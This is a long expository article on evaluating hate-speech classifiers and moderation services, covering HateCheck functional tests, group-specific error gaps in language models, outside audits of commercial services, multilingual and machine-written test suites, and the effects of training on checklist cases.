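The rule gives the same label to "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants", but it is as accurate as Perspective, the best of the four early classifiers. The two BERT models were 63.2% and 60.2% accurate. The rule benefits from the mix of cases, because 68.8% of them are hateful and flagging everything would be that accurate.

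Balanced accuracy removes that advantage, and Perspective then scores 68.9%, ahead of the rule. The BERT models still score below the rule, at 55.8% and 57.0%. They were not following the rule exactly, since they missed many hateful cases with slurs or misspellings, which the rule is assumed to catch.

The results by test are enough to identify the rule, but neither overall figure is. The rule scores 100% on 22 of the 29 tests and 0% on the other seven, which cover harmless words that look like slurs, reclaimed slurs, negated hate, neutral statements, praise, and two kinds of counter-speech. Reports of HateCheck results should therefore include the scores on those seven tests.

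### Four language models in 2026

Newer systems do far better on HateCheck. Willats, Pennington and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service in the spring of 2025 for *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025). The service's hate categories alone caught every hateful case and wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 harmless ones.

Wang and Song tested four models in September 2026 and found balanced accuracies of 95.3% to 96.6%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored lowest, but it still correctly classified 84.4% of the counter-speech that quotes hate, compared with at most 33% for the early BERT models and Perspective. A model that followed the keyword rule could not reach such scores.

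Wang and Song then looked for differences between groups. They used the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in identically for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful. For each template, they compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six:

excess error for group g = average over templates of (error on g − mean error on the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses a hateful statement about women and the same statement about only one of the six other groups, that template adds 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, to the sum for women. Only the group's name changes, so the difference cannot come from harder wording for some groups.

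Hy4 Preview missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or about 10%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. This gap was 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.4 to 11.2) for Hy4, 4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax's gap of 0.6 points could be due to chance. Hy4's 32 errors lower its overall score, measured as balanced accuracy, by only about 0.6 points.

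Hy4's stated reasons classed "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a protected characteristic. In 22 of 30 templates, its reasons described the missed statement about women as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group. A model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer, and Wang and Song coded the reasons by searching for set phrases. Still, moderators may see these reasons and rely on them.

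One simple explanation is that the instruction did not define hate speech. Wang and Song therefore repeated the test with HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition may have narrowed the gap a little, but it did not close it.

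Sending uncertain cases to human moderators would not solve the problem either. The models were no less confident about their errors on women than about their errors on other groups. MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors. If Hy4 missed a statement, it was likely to miss the misspelled version as well.

Röttger and colleagues had found the same weakness in BERT. Wang and Song conclude that it is structural, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The gap varies a lot between the four models, all from developers based in China, and similar errors in BERT and in a large language model could have different causes.

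### Shortcuts and disagreements over the definition

Some wrong answers on HateCheck reflect a different definition of hate speech rather than a shortcut. Of the 26 errors that Wang and Song's four models shared, 24 were disagreements over whether abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage", is hate speech. More varied training data would not settle that question, because someone has to choose a definition.

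Changing a service's settings can have a similar effect. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 413 of the harmless cases with all its harm categories switched on, but only 23 with just the hate categories. Many of the extra flags were probably correct answers to a broader question, such as whether a text contains harassment.

The gap for women is harder to classify. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "trans person" draws attention to a characteristic, so a reader could take "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat against one person and still see group hatred in the same threat against "that trans person". That doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening."

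That second kind of error looks much more like a shortcut, because changing one word changes the classifier's answer but not the correct label. HateCheck labels each hateful case as aimed at an individual or at a group in general, so researchers could measure the gap for each. Wang and Song give only a combined figure.

The added definition caused errors for immigrants. It mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess rate of missed hate against immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's output gave the reason that immigrants were not on the list. HateCheck counts immigrants under national origin, so a clearer definition might fix this. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* also found that the effect of a definition is hard to predict. In its tests of three smaller language models, more detailed definitions reduced missed hate in some cases and false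 alarms in others.

Differences between groups can also come from the test suite itself. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of this apparent bias, which resembles the "gay man" error, was difficulty with reclaimed slurs. They made up eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people, and HateCheck includes them for only some groups. On identical templates, the excess was 3.6 percentage points, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8. Flagging reclaimed slurs is still a problem for the people who use them, but it calls for a different remedy.

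### Other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Native speakers wrote the 36,582 cases by adapting the English ones. The new suite leaves out reclaimed slurs, which had no direct equivalent in most of the languages, and covers seven groups chosen separately for each language.

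The team trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Its F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, was 84.7 on held-out Spanish tweets but 69.5 on the Spanish checklist. The model correctly classified negated hate only 10% of the time in Hindi and 43.6% in Mandarin, its best language on that test. It correctly classified positive statements about protected groups 81.4% of the time in Italian and 40% in Hindi. The test cases are not exact translations of each other, which may explain some of the differences between languages.

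*HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six multilingual tests to a Hindi suite, and all the models it tested did very poorly on them. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) introduced suites for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. In its tests, current models had the most trouble with slang and also struggled with implicit hate and counter-speech. The paper's abstract names Tagalog as the hardest language, but its introduction names Vietnamese.

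Local experts used each country's laws to help choose the protected groups for SEAHateCheck. People living with HIV count as a protected group in the Philippine and Vietnamese suites but not in the others, and only the Thai suite covers vulnerable workers. The same sentence can therefore have different correct labels in neighbouring countries, so a model with one fixed definition of hate speech would fail in some countries even if it used no shortcuts.

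### Machine-written cases

Templates produce blunt, repetitive sentences that make the same accusation against every group, although people attack immigrants and disabled people, for example, in different ways. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) instead used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write new cases for 24 of HateCheck's 29 tests.

A second model then checked whether each case fitted its test. For negated hate, it checked that the text contained a negation. A program deleted the negating words, and the model checked that what remained was hateful. This filtering reduced 5,874 cases to 4,731.

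The new cases exposed errors that HateCheck had not. HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, did worse on the new cases than on HateCheck's in 10 of 13 tests of hate, in three of them by about 30 percentage points. It had been over 90% accurate on most of HateCheck's tests of explicit derogation, but it missed "Women are nothing more than objects for men's pleasure." The new hateful cases often contain no slurs or swearing, so HateBERT may have relied on those cues.

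On harmless text, by contrast, HateBERT did better on the machine-written cases in seven of 11 tests and worse in three. It gave HateCheck's sentences higher hate scores than the machine-written ones, whether or not the sentences were hateful, probably because it reacted to the blunt style of the templates. A developer who used only one suite would have misjudged one kind of error.

Machine-written suites have less reliable labels. In a sample of the filtered cases, human judges agreed with the intended label 92.7% of the time. One case in the suite calls for the eradication of all heterosexuals but is labelled non-hateful, although HateCheck's definition protects people on the basis of sexual orientation. GPT-3.5 also wrote few convincing examples of reclaimed slurs, the subject of one of the seven tests that expose a keyword rule.

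Jin and colleagues report that their test cases, which were written by a language model, are more natural than HateCheck's, because another language model predicts them more easily. But language models can often predict each other's text well, so this does not show that the cases resemble real posts.

SEAHateCheck combines both approaches. It has 13,579 template cases on which three native speakers agreed, and 19,802 machine-written cases, of which annotators checked only 400. The machine-written cases contain more slang, so developers could use them to look for weaknesses and use the human-checked cases for scores.

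### What a pass proves

Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result shows only that a classifier does not have a particular weakness on the listed cases. They recommend using HateCheck to supplement held-out tests on real posts, not to replace them. The cases are short, stand alone and have labels that nearly everyone accepted. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier handles long posts, replies that depend on a conversation, jokes, or the many posts on which annotators disagree.

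The number of cases can also make a pass look stronger than it is. Suppose a classifier gets all 133 cases of negated hate right. If they were independent random examples, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on such texts was below

1 − 0.05^(1/133) ≈ 2.2%

But the 133 cases appear to be 19 sentences, each written for seven groups. If a classifier treats the groups alike, only the 19 sentences provide separate evidence, and the limit rises to

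1 − 0.05^(1/19) ≈ 14.6%

Even this is optimistic about negated hate in general, because the researchers wrote the sentences rather than sampling them at random from a platform.

Whether a system passes may also depend on which groups the suite includes. Willats and colleagues filled HateCheck's templates with Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture whose members identify with animal characters), and counted attacks on them as hateful. The F1 score of OpenAI's hate categories fell from 0.996 to 0.923, while that of LlamaGuard 3, an open moderation model, fell from 0.887 to 0.420. None of the three groups is protected under HateCheck's definition, so a system could be right not to flag these attacks. The experiment therefore can't show whether the scores fell because the systems use a narrow definition of hate or because they rely on familiar identity terms. It shows that good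 results for HateCheck's seven groups may not carry over to a platform that protects others.

Finally, a model may have been trained on the test's answers. Röttger's *Dataset Card for HateCheck* describes a public file with all 3,728 cases and their labels, licensed for anyone to reuse. Developers of language models collect huge amounts of text from the internet and rarely publish full lists of what they collected. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* could rule out earlier exposure to HateCheck for only one of its three models, Flan-T5. For the other two, Llama-3 and Mistral, it found no clear information about the training data.

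Exposure does not mean that a model memorised the labels. Hy4 misclassified statements about women but correctly classified the same statements about other groups, which would be unlikely if it had memorised the whole file. A perfect or nearly perfect score, such as OpenAI's, leaves too few errors to look for such a pattern. A better check would be to write new templates for the same 29 behaviours and keep them private until the test.

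## Moderation systems in use: audits from outside

Many websites buy moderation from a company instead of training their own classifier. The site sends each text to the company's service and gets back a score, or several scores for categories such as insults and threats. Customers and outside researchers usually can't inspect the model or its training data, but researchers can choose which texts to send. They can estimate the false positive and false negative rates by sending labelled texts, and measure how much a single word changes the score by sending counterfactual pairs.

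An auditor can't tell from scores alone why a service relies on a word or what happens to a post, which depends on the site. A company can also replace its model at any time, so an audit's results may soon be out of date.

### Five services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues audited Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. In an interview about the audit, *Lost in Content Moderation* (Weizenbaum Institute, 2025), Hartmann points out that even small blogs and newspapers can easily use such services. The team sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They ran the main tests in spring and repeated them in summer, with consistent results.

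They used four datasets. Civil Comments has long comments written by people, and HateXplain has short posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied hate. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written texts, many of them hateful but without slurs or swearing. The table gives both error rates, in percent, for three of the datasets.

| Service | ToxiGen: false positives | ToxiGen: missed hate | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: missed hate | HateXplain: false positives | HateXplain: missed hate |
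|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 | 51.9 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Google | 39.1 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 1.8 | 76.8 | 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 | 63.9 | 20.4 | 28.1 | 61.2 | 10.3 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 | 33.2 | 17.1 | 25.6 | 41.1 | 8.9 |
| Perspective | 1.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 20.9 | 42.3 | 20.6 |

OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate is doubtful. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the two error rates imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. An accuracy of 70.3% would mean that the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

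Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts and wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have helped, because Perspective scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one 82.9% of the time (a measure called AUC). Google's service had an AUC of 52.2% on HateXplain, barely better than chance, so no threshold would have made it useful there.

Jigsaw reports AUCs of 97–99% for Perspective on its own held-out test set. Hartmann and colleagues found an AUC of 97.2% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, but only 70–83% on the other three datasets they tested. Shortcuts would produce such a drop, but so would harder texts or a different definition of hate.

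### Google's 385 flags

The audit's sample includes 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. At most 200 of those were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

This looks like an extreme case of the "gay man" error, but the way the researchers combined scores may have contributed. Google's service returns a score for each of 16 categories. For each service, Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched a dataset and took the highest score among them. Their list for Google includes "religion and belief", "health", "finance" and "firearms and weapons", which are topics rather than kinds of abuse. A harmless sentence about Jewish people should score high on "religion and belief". If the audit used that score, it counted a correct topic score as a false positive for hate speech.

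Several other results fit this explanation. On ToxiGen, Google's scores were worst at separating hateful from harmless texts about disabled, Jewish and Muslim people, the groups most likely to trigger "health" or "religion and belief". "Weapon" and "tax" were among the words that contributed most to its false positives. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" also changed its scores less than the researchers had expected from its high false-positive rates. They could not explain this, but it may be because both words would trigger the religion category. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the service over-flagged in several configurations, however, so the topic categories may not explain everything.

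### Swapping identities and crediting words

For a more controlled test, the team listed 34 terms for marginalised groups and paired each with a term for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" and "women" with "men". They swapped the terms in 25,738 short artificial sentences from templates by Dixon and colleagues, and in 9,190 sentences from HateXplain.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of all five services. Replacing "gay" with its counterpart lowered the score by an average of 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale, enough to move many texts across a threshold. The effects for women and Black people were small. Sentences about Latino people mostly scored lower than the same sentences about white people. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to Jewish and Muslim terms, but only in harmless sentences. In hateful sentences, the other words had probably raised the score so much that the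 group's name could add little. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

The artificial sentences are better evidence than the HateXplain ones. About 97% of the HateXplain sentences with Muslim terms were labeled hateful, so they provide little evidence about harmless text. Swapping one group for another also changed the meaning of some sentences. One sentence repeats the antisemitic claim that Jews run the government, and the edited version makes the same claim about Christians. A careful reader might well rate the edited version as less hateful.

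The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision by hiding words in different combinations and recording how the score changed. In harmless ToxiGen texts that OpenAI's service had flagged, the five words that contributed most were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 words were identity terms. In the texts that the services had missed, words like "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score. The team analysed only errors, so these lists don't show whether the same words helped the services make correct decisions.

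Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 hateful texts that the services had missed, and assigned each a likely cause. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of a service's false positives. Other false positives described hateful events without endorsing them, quoted hate to criticise it, or contained slurs and swearing used without hate. The researchers considered 2–13% of the supposed false positives hateful after all. They looked at the word contributions while assigning causes, so their reading does not independently confirm that identity terms caused the errors.

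Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely disproportionately on identity terms. The swaps support this for "gay" in particular, but the evidence for other terms varies more between services, and many of the errors had other causes.

### One rule, two kinds of error

A service that relies on group names and slurs will flag harmless sentences and miss hateful ones. It gives a high score to "I am a gay man" and a low one to the sentence about melanin and human worth, which names no group. Any threshold low enough to catch the second sentence also flags the first, so correcting both errors requires training the service to score the second higher than the first.

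Many of the hand-checked errors were of the second kind. Implied hate, such as jokes and sarcasm, made up 19–28% of each service's misses, and another 8–15% referred to a group by an unusual name that the service apparently did not recognise.

On some platforms the cue is a slur rather than a group's ordinary name. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming site Twitch, includes jokes about Black people, Muslims and Jews that Twitch's filter let through. When the researchers replaced the group's name with a slur and changed nothing else, the filter blocked the jokes. The originals were already hateful, so the filter had reacted to the slur and missed the insult. Because the examples come from the filter's misses, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

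A word with an unrelated second meaning can also mislead a classifier. On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel during a podcast with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, calling the content "harmful and dangerous". It restored the channel within 24 hours and gave no specific reason. Radić suspected that talk of "black against white" was to blame. To see whether classifiers make this mistake, *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2020) collected 681,995 comments from five chess channels. It published 1,000 annotated comments, including harmless chess talk that existing classifiers had labelled as hate speech.

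This makes Radić's suspicion plausible but doesn't show why YouTube blocked him, since the researchers tested classifiers other than YouTube's. The 1,000 comments also can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the researchers assembled them to be difficult. Replacing "black" and "white" with "dark" and "light" in the same comments would show how much the colour words mattered.

### Seven systems, 1.3 million sentences

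Services also disagree with one another. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared three moderation services (OpenAI's, Mistral's and Perspective) and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). All four language models are old by late-2026 standards.

According to *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the study, each sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and a phrase that was usually hateful but sometimes neutral or positive. Some sentences also ended with a call to exclude or harm the group. The researchers combined the parts in every possible way, which put every group into the same sentences and produced more than 1.3 million of them.

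The systems' ratings differed less for statements about sexual orientation, race and gender than for statements about education, class and personal interests. They also varied widely for statements about Christians. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to label a sentence as hate speech.

These disagreements don't show which system is wrong, because many definitions of hate speech don't cover groups defined by education or personal interests. The positive sentences with slurs come closer to testing for a shortcut. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated sentences like "All [slur] are great people" as harmful, while the other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment. But a platform might reasonably forbid the slur even in a compliment, so this disagreement is also partly about policy.

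### Machine-written hate and a repeat of the test

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, on 7,838 texts about 34 groups. Six language models wrote the texts, and three of the researchers labelled them. Perspective's F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. When the researchers removed one word at a time, "gay" had the most influence on three detectors: Perspective, OpenAI's service and a public classifier called TweetHate.

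On human-written texts, however, Perspective did better for gay people (0.804) than for straight people (0.757). A low score for one group may therefore reflect both the texts about that group and how the detector treats the group's name.

Swearing may also have caused some of Perspective's errors. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of the harmless texts written by GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those written by GPT-4. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53% of GPT-4's, often used for emphasis in praise. They did not retest the texts with the swearing removed, and GPT-4's texts also differed in other ways, such as having a more varied vocabulary.

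*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the study and found Perspective's overall F1 score almost unchanged, at 0.819 compared with 0.821 originally. But the paper reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one whose author is glad to be gay.

The 508 can't be right as a count of separate texts about gay people, because the original dataset has about 230 texts per group on average, and Becker and colleagues' own new dataset has 314 about gay people. They attribute the problem to the thresholds they chose, because it disappeared when they used the original study's results. But even if a poor threshold made Perspective flag every harmless text about gay people, the number flagged could not exceed the number in the dataset. There may be a counting error, such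 as assigning texts about other groups to this one. The identity swaps of 2024 are better evidence that "gay" raises scores.

Becker and colleagues also rechecked two of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited. OpenAI has deprecated the text-moderation model tested in 2024. Its successor, omni-moderation, had the same F1 score as the old model in the repeat study (0.838) but was slightly harder to fool with deliberately altered texts. Perspective, which is due to close at the end of 2026, still worked for the repeat study. The figures for Amazon, Google and Microsoft describe the services as they were in 2024, when Google's documentation named PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, as the basis of its service.

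### On a representative day

Hate is rare on real platforms, so a larger share of a service's flags would be wrong there than in these audits. Suppose 70 of 10,000 posts were hateful, as in the average sample of Tonneau and colleagues, and Perspective made errors at the same rates as on Civil Comments. It would catch about 55 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 328 harmless ones, so one flag in seven would be right. A service with Google's error rates would wrongly flag about 5,800 posts.

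Tonneau and colleagues measured Perspective's performance on real tweets. In English, its average precision was 95.1% on HateCheck but 10.1% on a random sample of one day's tweets. It did better on tweets in French (37.7%) and Spanish (34.1%), and on English-language tweets from India (42.9%). On tweets from Nigeria, it scored 8.6%, while the best public classifier for that country scored 30.9%.

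Both missed hate and false flags contribute to the low figures. The researchers tried every threshold on the best classifier for each language or country, and none let it catch more than half of the hate while being right about more than half of its flags. When they read high-scoring tweets that were neither hateful nor offensive, they found many that mentioned someone else's hate speech. One asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the rest of the conversation. Better cues would not solve that problem for a classifier that sees only the reply.

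Tonneau and colleagues concluded that these classifiers make too many mistakes to remove posts automatically. They found that platforms could catch a high share of hate speech only if people reviewed many flagged posts.

### Why the results for women conflict

Hartmann and colleagues report that the services moderated texts about women most accurately. But on HateCheck, which uses the same templates for each group, an early BERT model and at least two of Wang and Song's language models missed more hate against women than against other groups.

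Part of the conflict may come from testing different systems, since the HateCheck results did not suggest that Perspective or OpenAI's service performed especially poorly on test cases about women.

The audit's result also varies more across services and datasets than its summary suggests. For each group, the researchers mixed texts about that group with an equal number from the whole dataset and measured AUC. Averaged over the five services and the three datasets with group figures, AUC was highest for women, at about 81%, and about 79% for Asian people. But women had the highest AUC in only five of the 15 combinations of service and dataset. Four of those were on ToxiGen, where the sample had just 202 texts about women. OpenAI's service had its lowest ToxiGen AUC for women.

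A single classifier could produce both results. Suppose it adds a score for a text's wording to a score for the group's name, and flags the text if the total is above 0.5. In this invented example, "women" adds 0.05 and "Muslims" adds 0.30.

| Text | Wording alone | About women | About Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated but harmless | 0.25 | 0.30 (passed) | 0.55 (flagged) |
| Hateful, without strong language | 0.40 | 0.45 (passed) | 0.70 (flagged) |
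| Hateful, with strong language | 0.60 | 0.65 (flagged) | 0.90 (flagged) |

On a dataset split equally between the first and third kinds of text, the classifier correctly labels every text about women but only half of those about Muslims. On a checklist of the second kind, it misses all the hate against women and catches all the hate against Muslims. Because the classifier reacts weakly to the word "women", it avoids false alarms on texts about women but flags hate against them only when the wording is stronger.

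Differences in the collected texts can have a similar effect. If the hateful posts about women in a dataset are unusually blatant, a classifier will do well on them however it treats the word "women". Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of groups assumes that the texts about each group are equally hard to classify. AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a post, so a service that scored all texts about women slightly too low could have a high AUC and still miss more hate.

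The audit swaps identity terms in otherwise identical texts, but it compares women only with men, not with Muslims or gay people. To settle the question for these services, researchers would need to send each one the same hateful sentences about every group and count how many it misses for each group at a fixed threshold.

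## Training on checklist cases: what improves and what breaks

When a classifier fails a functional test, its developers have labelled examples of what it gets wrong. An obvious next step is to train on these or similar examples, as Röttger and colleagues proposed for HateCheck despite the risk of new biases. A checklist is also a dataset, and its surface cues can correlate with its labels as they do in a collection of tweets.

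### Withholding parts of HateCheck

In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on one of the two tweet datasets used in the original HateCheck paper, then continued training it on HateCheck cases. A random split of HateCheck would be a weak test because one template produces many nearly identical cases, so they repeated the experiment with whole parts of HateCheck withheld, training on half of the remaining cases each time.

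| Withheld from training | Number of splits | Accuracy on withheld cases, compared with BERT trained only on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| A random half of the cases | 1 | Much higher |
| All cases about one group | 7 | Higher |
| One functional test | 29 | Higher, but by less than for groups |
| One class of functional tests | 11 | No significant change |

Withholding a group or a functional test from training shows whether the training helps with people or behaviours that the checklist omits. HateCheck also sorts its 29 functional tests into 11 classes, such as negation, counter-speech and spelling variations. Withholding a whole class tests BERT on a kind of text unlike any of the cases it trained on. The paper's abstract reports that performance decreased on withheld classes, but the decreases were not statistically significant (p = 0.72 and p = 0.17 for the two tweet datasets).

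The gain for withheld groups is less impressive than it looks. HateCheck fills most of its templates with the same seven groups. If half of the cases about the other six groups are in the training data, the chance that BERT has seen none of the six other versions of a sentence is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

BERT had therefore almost always seen the same sentence, with its label, about another group. It only had to learn to treat the new group's name like the others. Learning this would still help a classifier that misses more hate against women than against other groups, and the effect may extend beyond HateCheck's templates. BERT's estimated probability that a tweet calling men disgusting was hateful rose from 21% to 98%, although HateCheck has no cases about men.

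Withholding single functional tests has a similar problem. For 22 of the 29 tests, every other test in the same class has the same label. All five tests of misspelled text are labeled hateful, for example, and both tests of neutral or positive statements about groups are labeled harmless. BERT could have done well on a withheld test by learning which label goes with that form of text. This may be why the gain disappeared when the rest of the class was withheld too.

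Luz de Araujo and Roth also put some of the withheld cases in the validation set, which they used to choose settings such as the learning rate, so even the results on withheld cases may be slightly optimistic.

### A request for a scholarship

Training on HateCheck made BERT worse at classifying real tweets. Before this training, BERT's F1 score, averaged over hateful and non-hateful tweets, was 69.7 on one dataset and 71.7 on the other. After it, both versions of BERT scored significantly lower on both datasets. A BERT model trained on HateCheck alone scored much lower still.

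Hate is much rarer in the tweets than in HateCheck, but the researchers weighted the two labels to count equally in training, so this difference probably doesn't explain most of the drop. They suggest that BERT had overfitted to HateCheck, whose short, blunt sentences are unlike tweets.

One of the tweets on which BERT's prediction changed most after training on HateCheck is harmless. Its writer asks for a scholarship, typing a space after every letter, then adds "please sir listen to me". BERT's estimated probability that the tweet was non-hateful fell from 98.5% before the training to 1.4% after it.

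HateCheck contains 173 cases with spaces added between letters, because people disguise hateful words this way, and all 173 are hateful. BERT seems to have learned that spaced-out letters are a sign of hate. HateCheck could not have exposed this shortcut, since flagging all spaced-out text gives the right answer on every such case.

The same class of cases may also have improved BERT. The probability it gave that a tweet with a misspelled slur was hateful rose from 5% to nearly 100%, in line with the tweet's label. Threats are another one-sided cue. They are always hateful in HateCheck, and after training, BERT flagged a tweet whose author boasts about her shooting but attacks no protected group.

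These are some of the most extreme changes among thousands of tweets, so they don't show how often the new shortcuts cause errors. Luz de Araujo and Roth did not test the spacing cue directly, which they could have done by adding spaces to harmless tweets. It is also unclear from the F1 scores whether false alarms or missed hate increased more. The examples include both kinds of error. In one case of missed hate, BERT's confidence that a tweet was hateful fell from 98% to less than 1%.

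### Mixing checklist cases with ordinary data

BERT may have lost some of its skill on tweets because the second round of training included none. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, tested this explanation on three other tasks, which were classifying sentiment, recognising duplicate questions, and answering questions about a passage. They used the test suites that Ribeiro and colleagues had published with CheckList. After BERT's ordinary training, they trained it further on either checklist cases alone or a mixture of those cases and ordinary data.

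They combined the average pass rate on the checklist, s_T, with the score on ordinary data, s_D, in one number:

G = 2 · s_T · s_D / (s_T + s_D)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A model that passes 90% of the checklist but scores 3.8% on ordinary data gets 7.3%. In the table, "familiar tests" are functional tests for which BERT had trained on other cases. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns show G.

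| Task and training | Ordinary data | G, familiar tests | G, withheld tests | G, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: ordinary data only | 91.7 | n/a | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Sentiment: then checklist | 82.3 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| Sentiment: then mixture | 90.8 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicates: ordinary data only | 91.3 | n/a | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Duplicates: then checklist | 89.4 | 93.3 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
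| Duplicates: then mixture | 91.8 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading: ordinary data only | 84.6 | n/a | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Reading: then checklist | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Reading: then mixture | 83.4 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

The mixture prevented most of the damage to ordinary performance, but the improvements did not carry over reliably to new kinds of test. On classes of test withheld from training, performance improved clearly in sentiment analysis, hardly changed in duplicate-question detection, and got worse in reading comprehension. All three tasks improved greatly on familiar tests, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

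Reading performance collapsed because a model can pass an invariance test by always giving the same answer. Some of the reading models learned to answer both invariance tests and ordinary questions with the first word, a full stop or nothing at all. They still answered the checklist's labelled questions almost perfectly.

A sentiment model trained only on tests that compare predictions learned a similar solution. It labelled 95% of ordinary film-review sentences negative, when about 47% were, but it labelled less than 1% of the checklist's labelled sentences negative. In their first study, the researchers had suggested that invariance tests might prevent shortcuts like the one about spaced letters. The later results suggest that developers would need to combine these tests with labelled examples.

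Training on one half of a contrast can also make a model worse at the other half. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicate questions, but swapping the names in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes its meaning. A model trained only on the first kind of pair may label every pair with swapped names a duplicate. HateCheck's negation class has a similar contrast between hateful sentences that deny a group's worth and harmless ones like "No [group] deserves to die."

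Luz de Araujo and Roth tried seven techniques meant to reduce overfitting. The best average result came from combining the mixture with stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Average G was 71.7 with ordinary training, 78.8 with the mixture alone, and 79.2 with the mixture and stronger dropout, so the choice of data mattered much more than the technique.

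Updating only the last layer on checklist cases preserved reading performance, at 84.1%, but brought smaller gains on familiar tests. Three techniques that treat each functional test as a separate source of data did badly when BERT trained on the mixture from the start. They counted the ordinary data as only one of up to 54 sources, so BERT probably trained on too little of it. The researchers do not recommend training on functional tests with current methods.

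### Inoculation: what does a small dose show?

A short period of training on difficult cases can also help explain why a model fails them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, gave models a small number of examples from a challenge dataset, then tested them on both that dataset and the original one. They distinguish three outcomes:

- If the model now does well on both, its original training data probably lacked such examples.
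- If neither score changes, the model itself may be unable to handle them.
- If the original score drops, the two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains cues that the other does not.

They found all three with models older than BERT. Some of their challenge examples for natural language inference added the phrase "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which misled models that treated negation as a sign of contradiction. Training one model on only 100 of these examples, less than 0.03% as many as in its original training data, closed more than 90% of the gap in accuracy. But extra training on examples with spelling errors brought little improvement, even for a version of the model that took individual letters as input.

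The third outcome occurred on a test of numerical reasoning, where the same model closed the whole gap with 100 examples but did substantially worse on the original data. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. About 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three simple rules correctly labeled more than 80% of the test.

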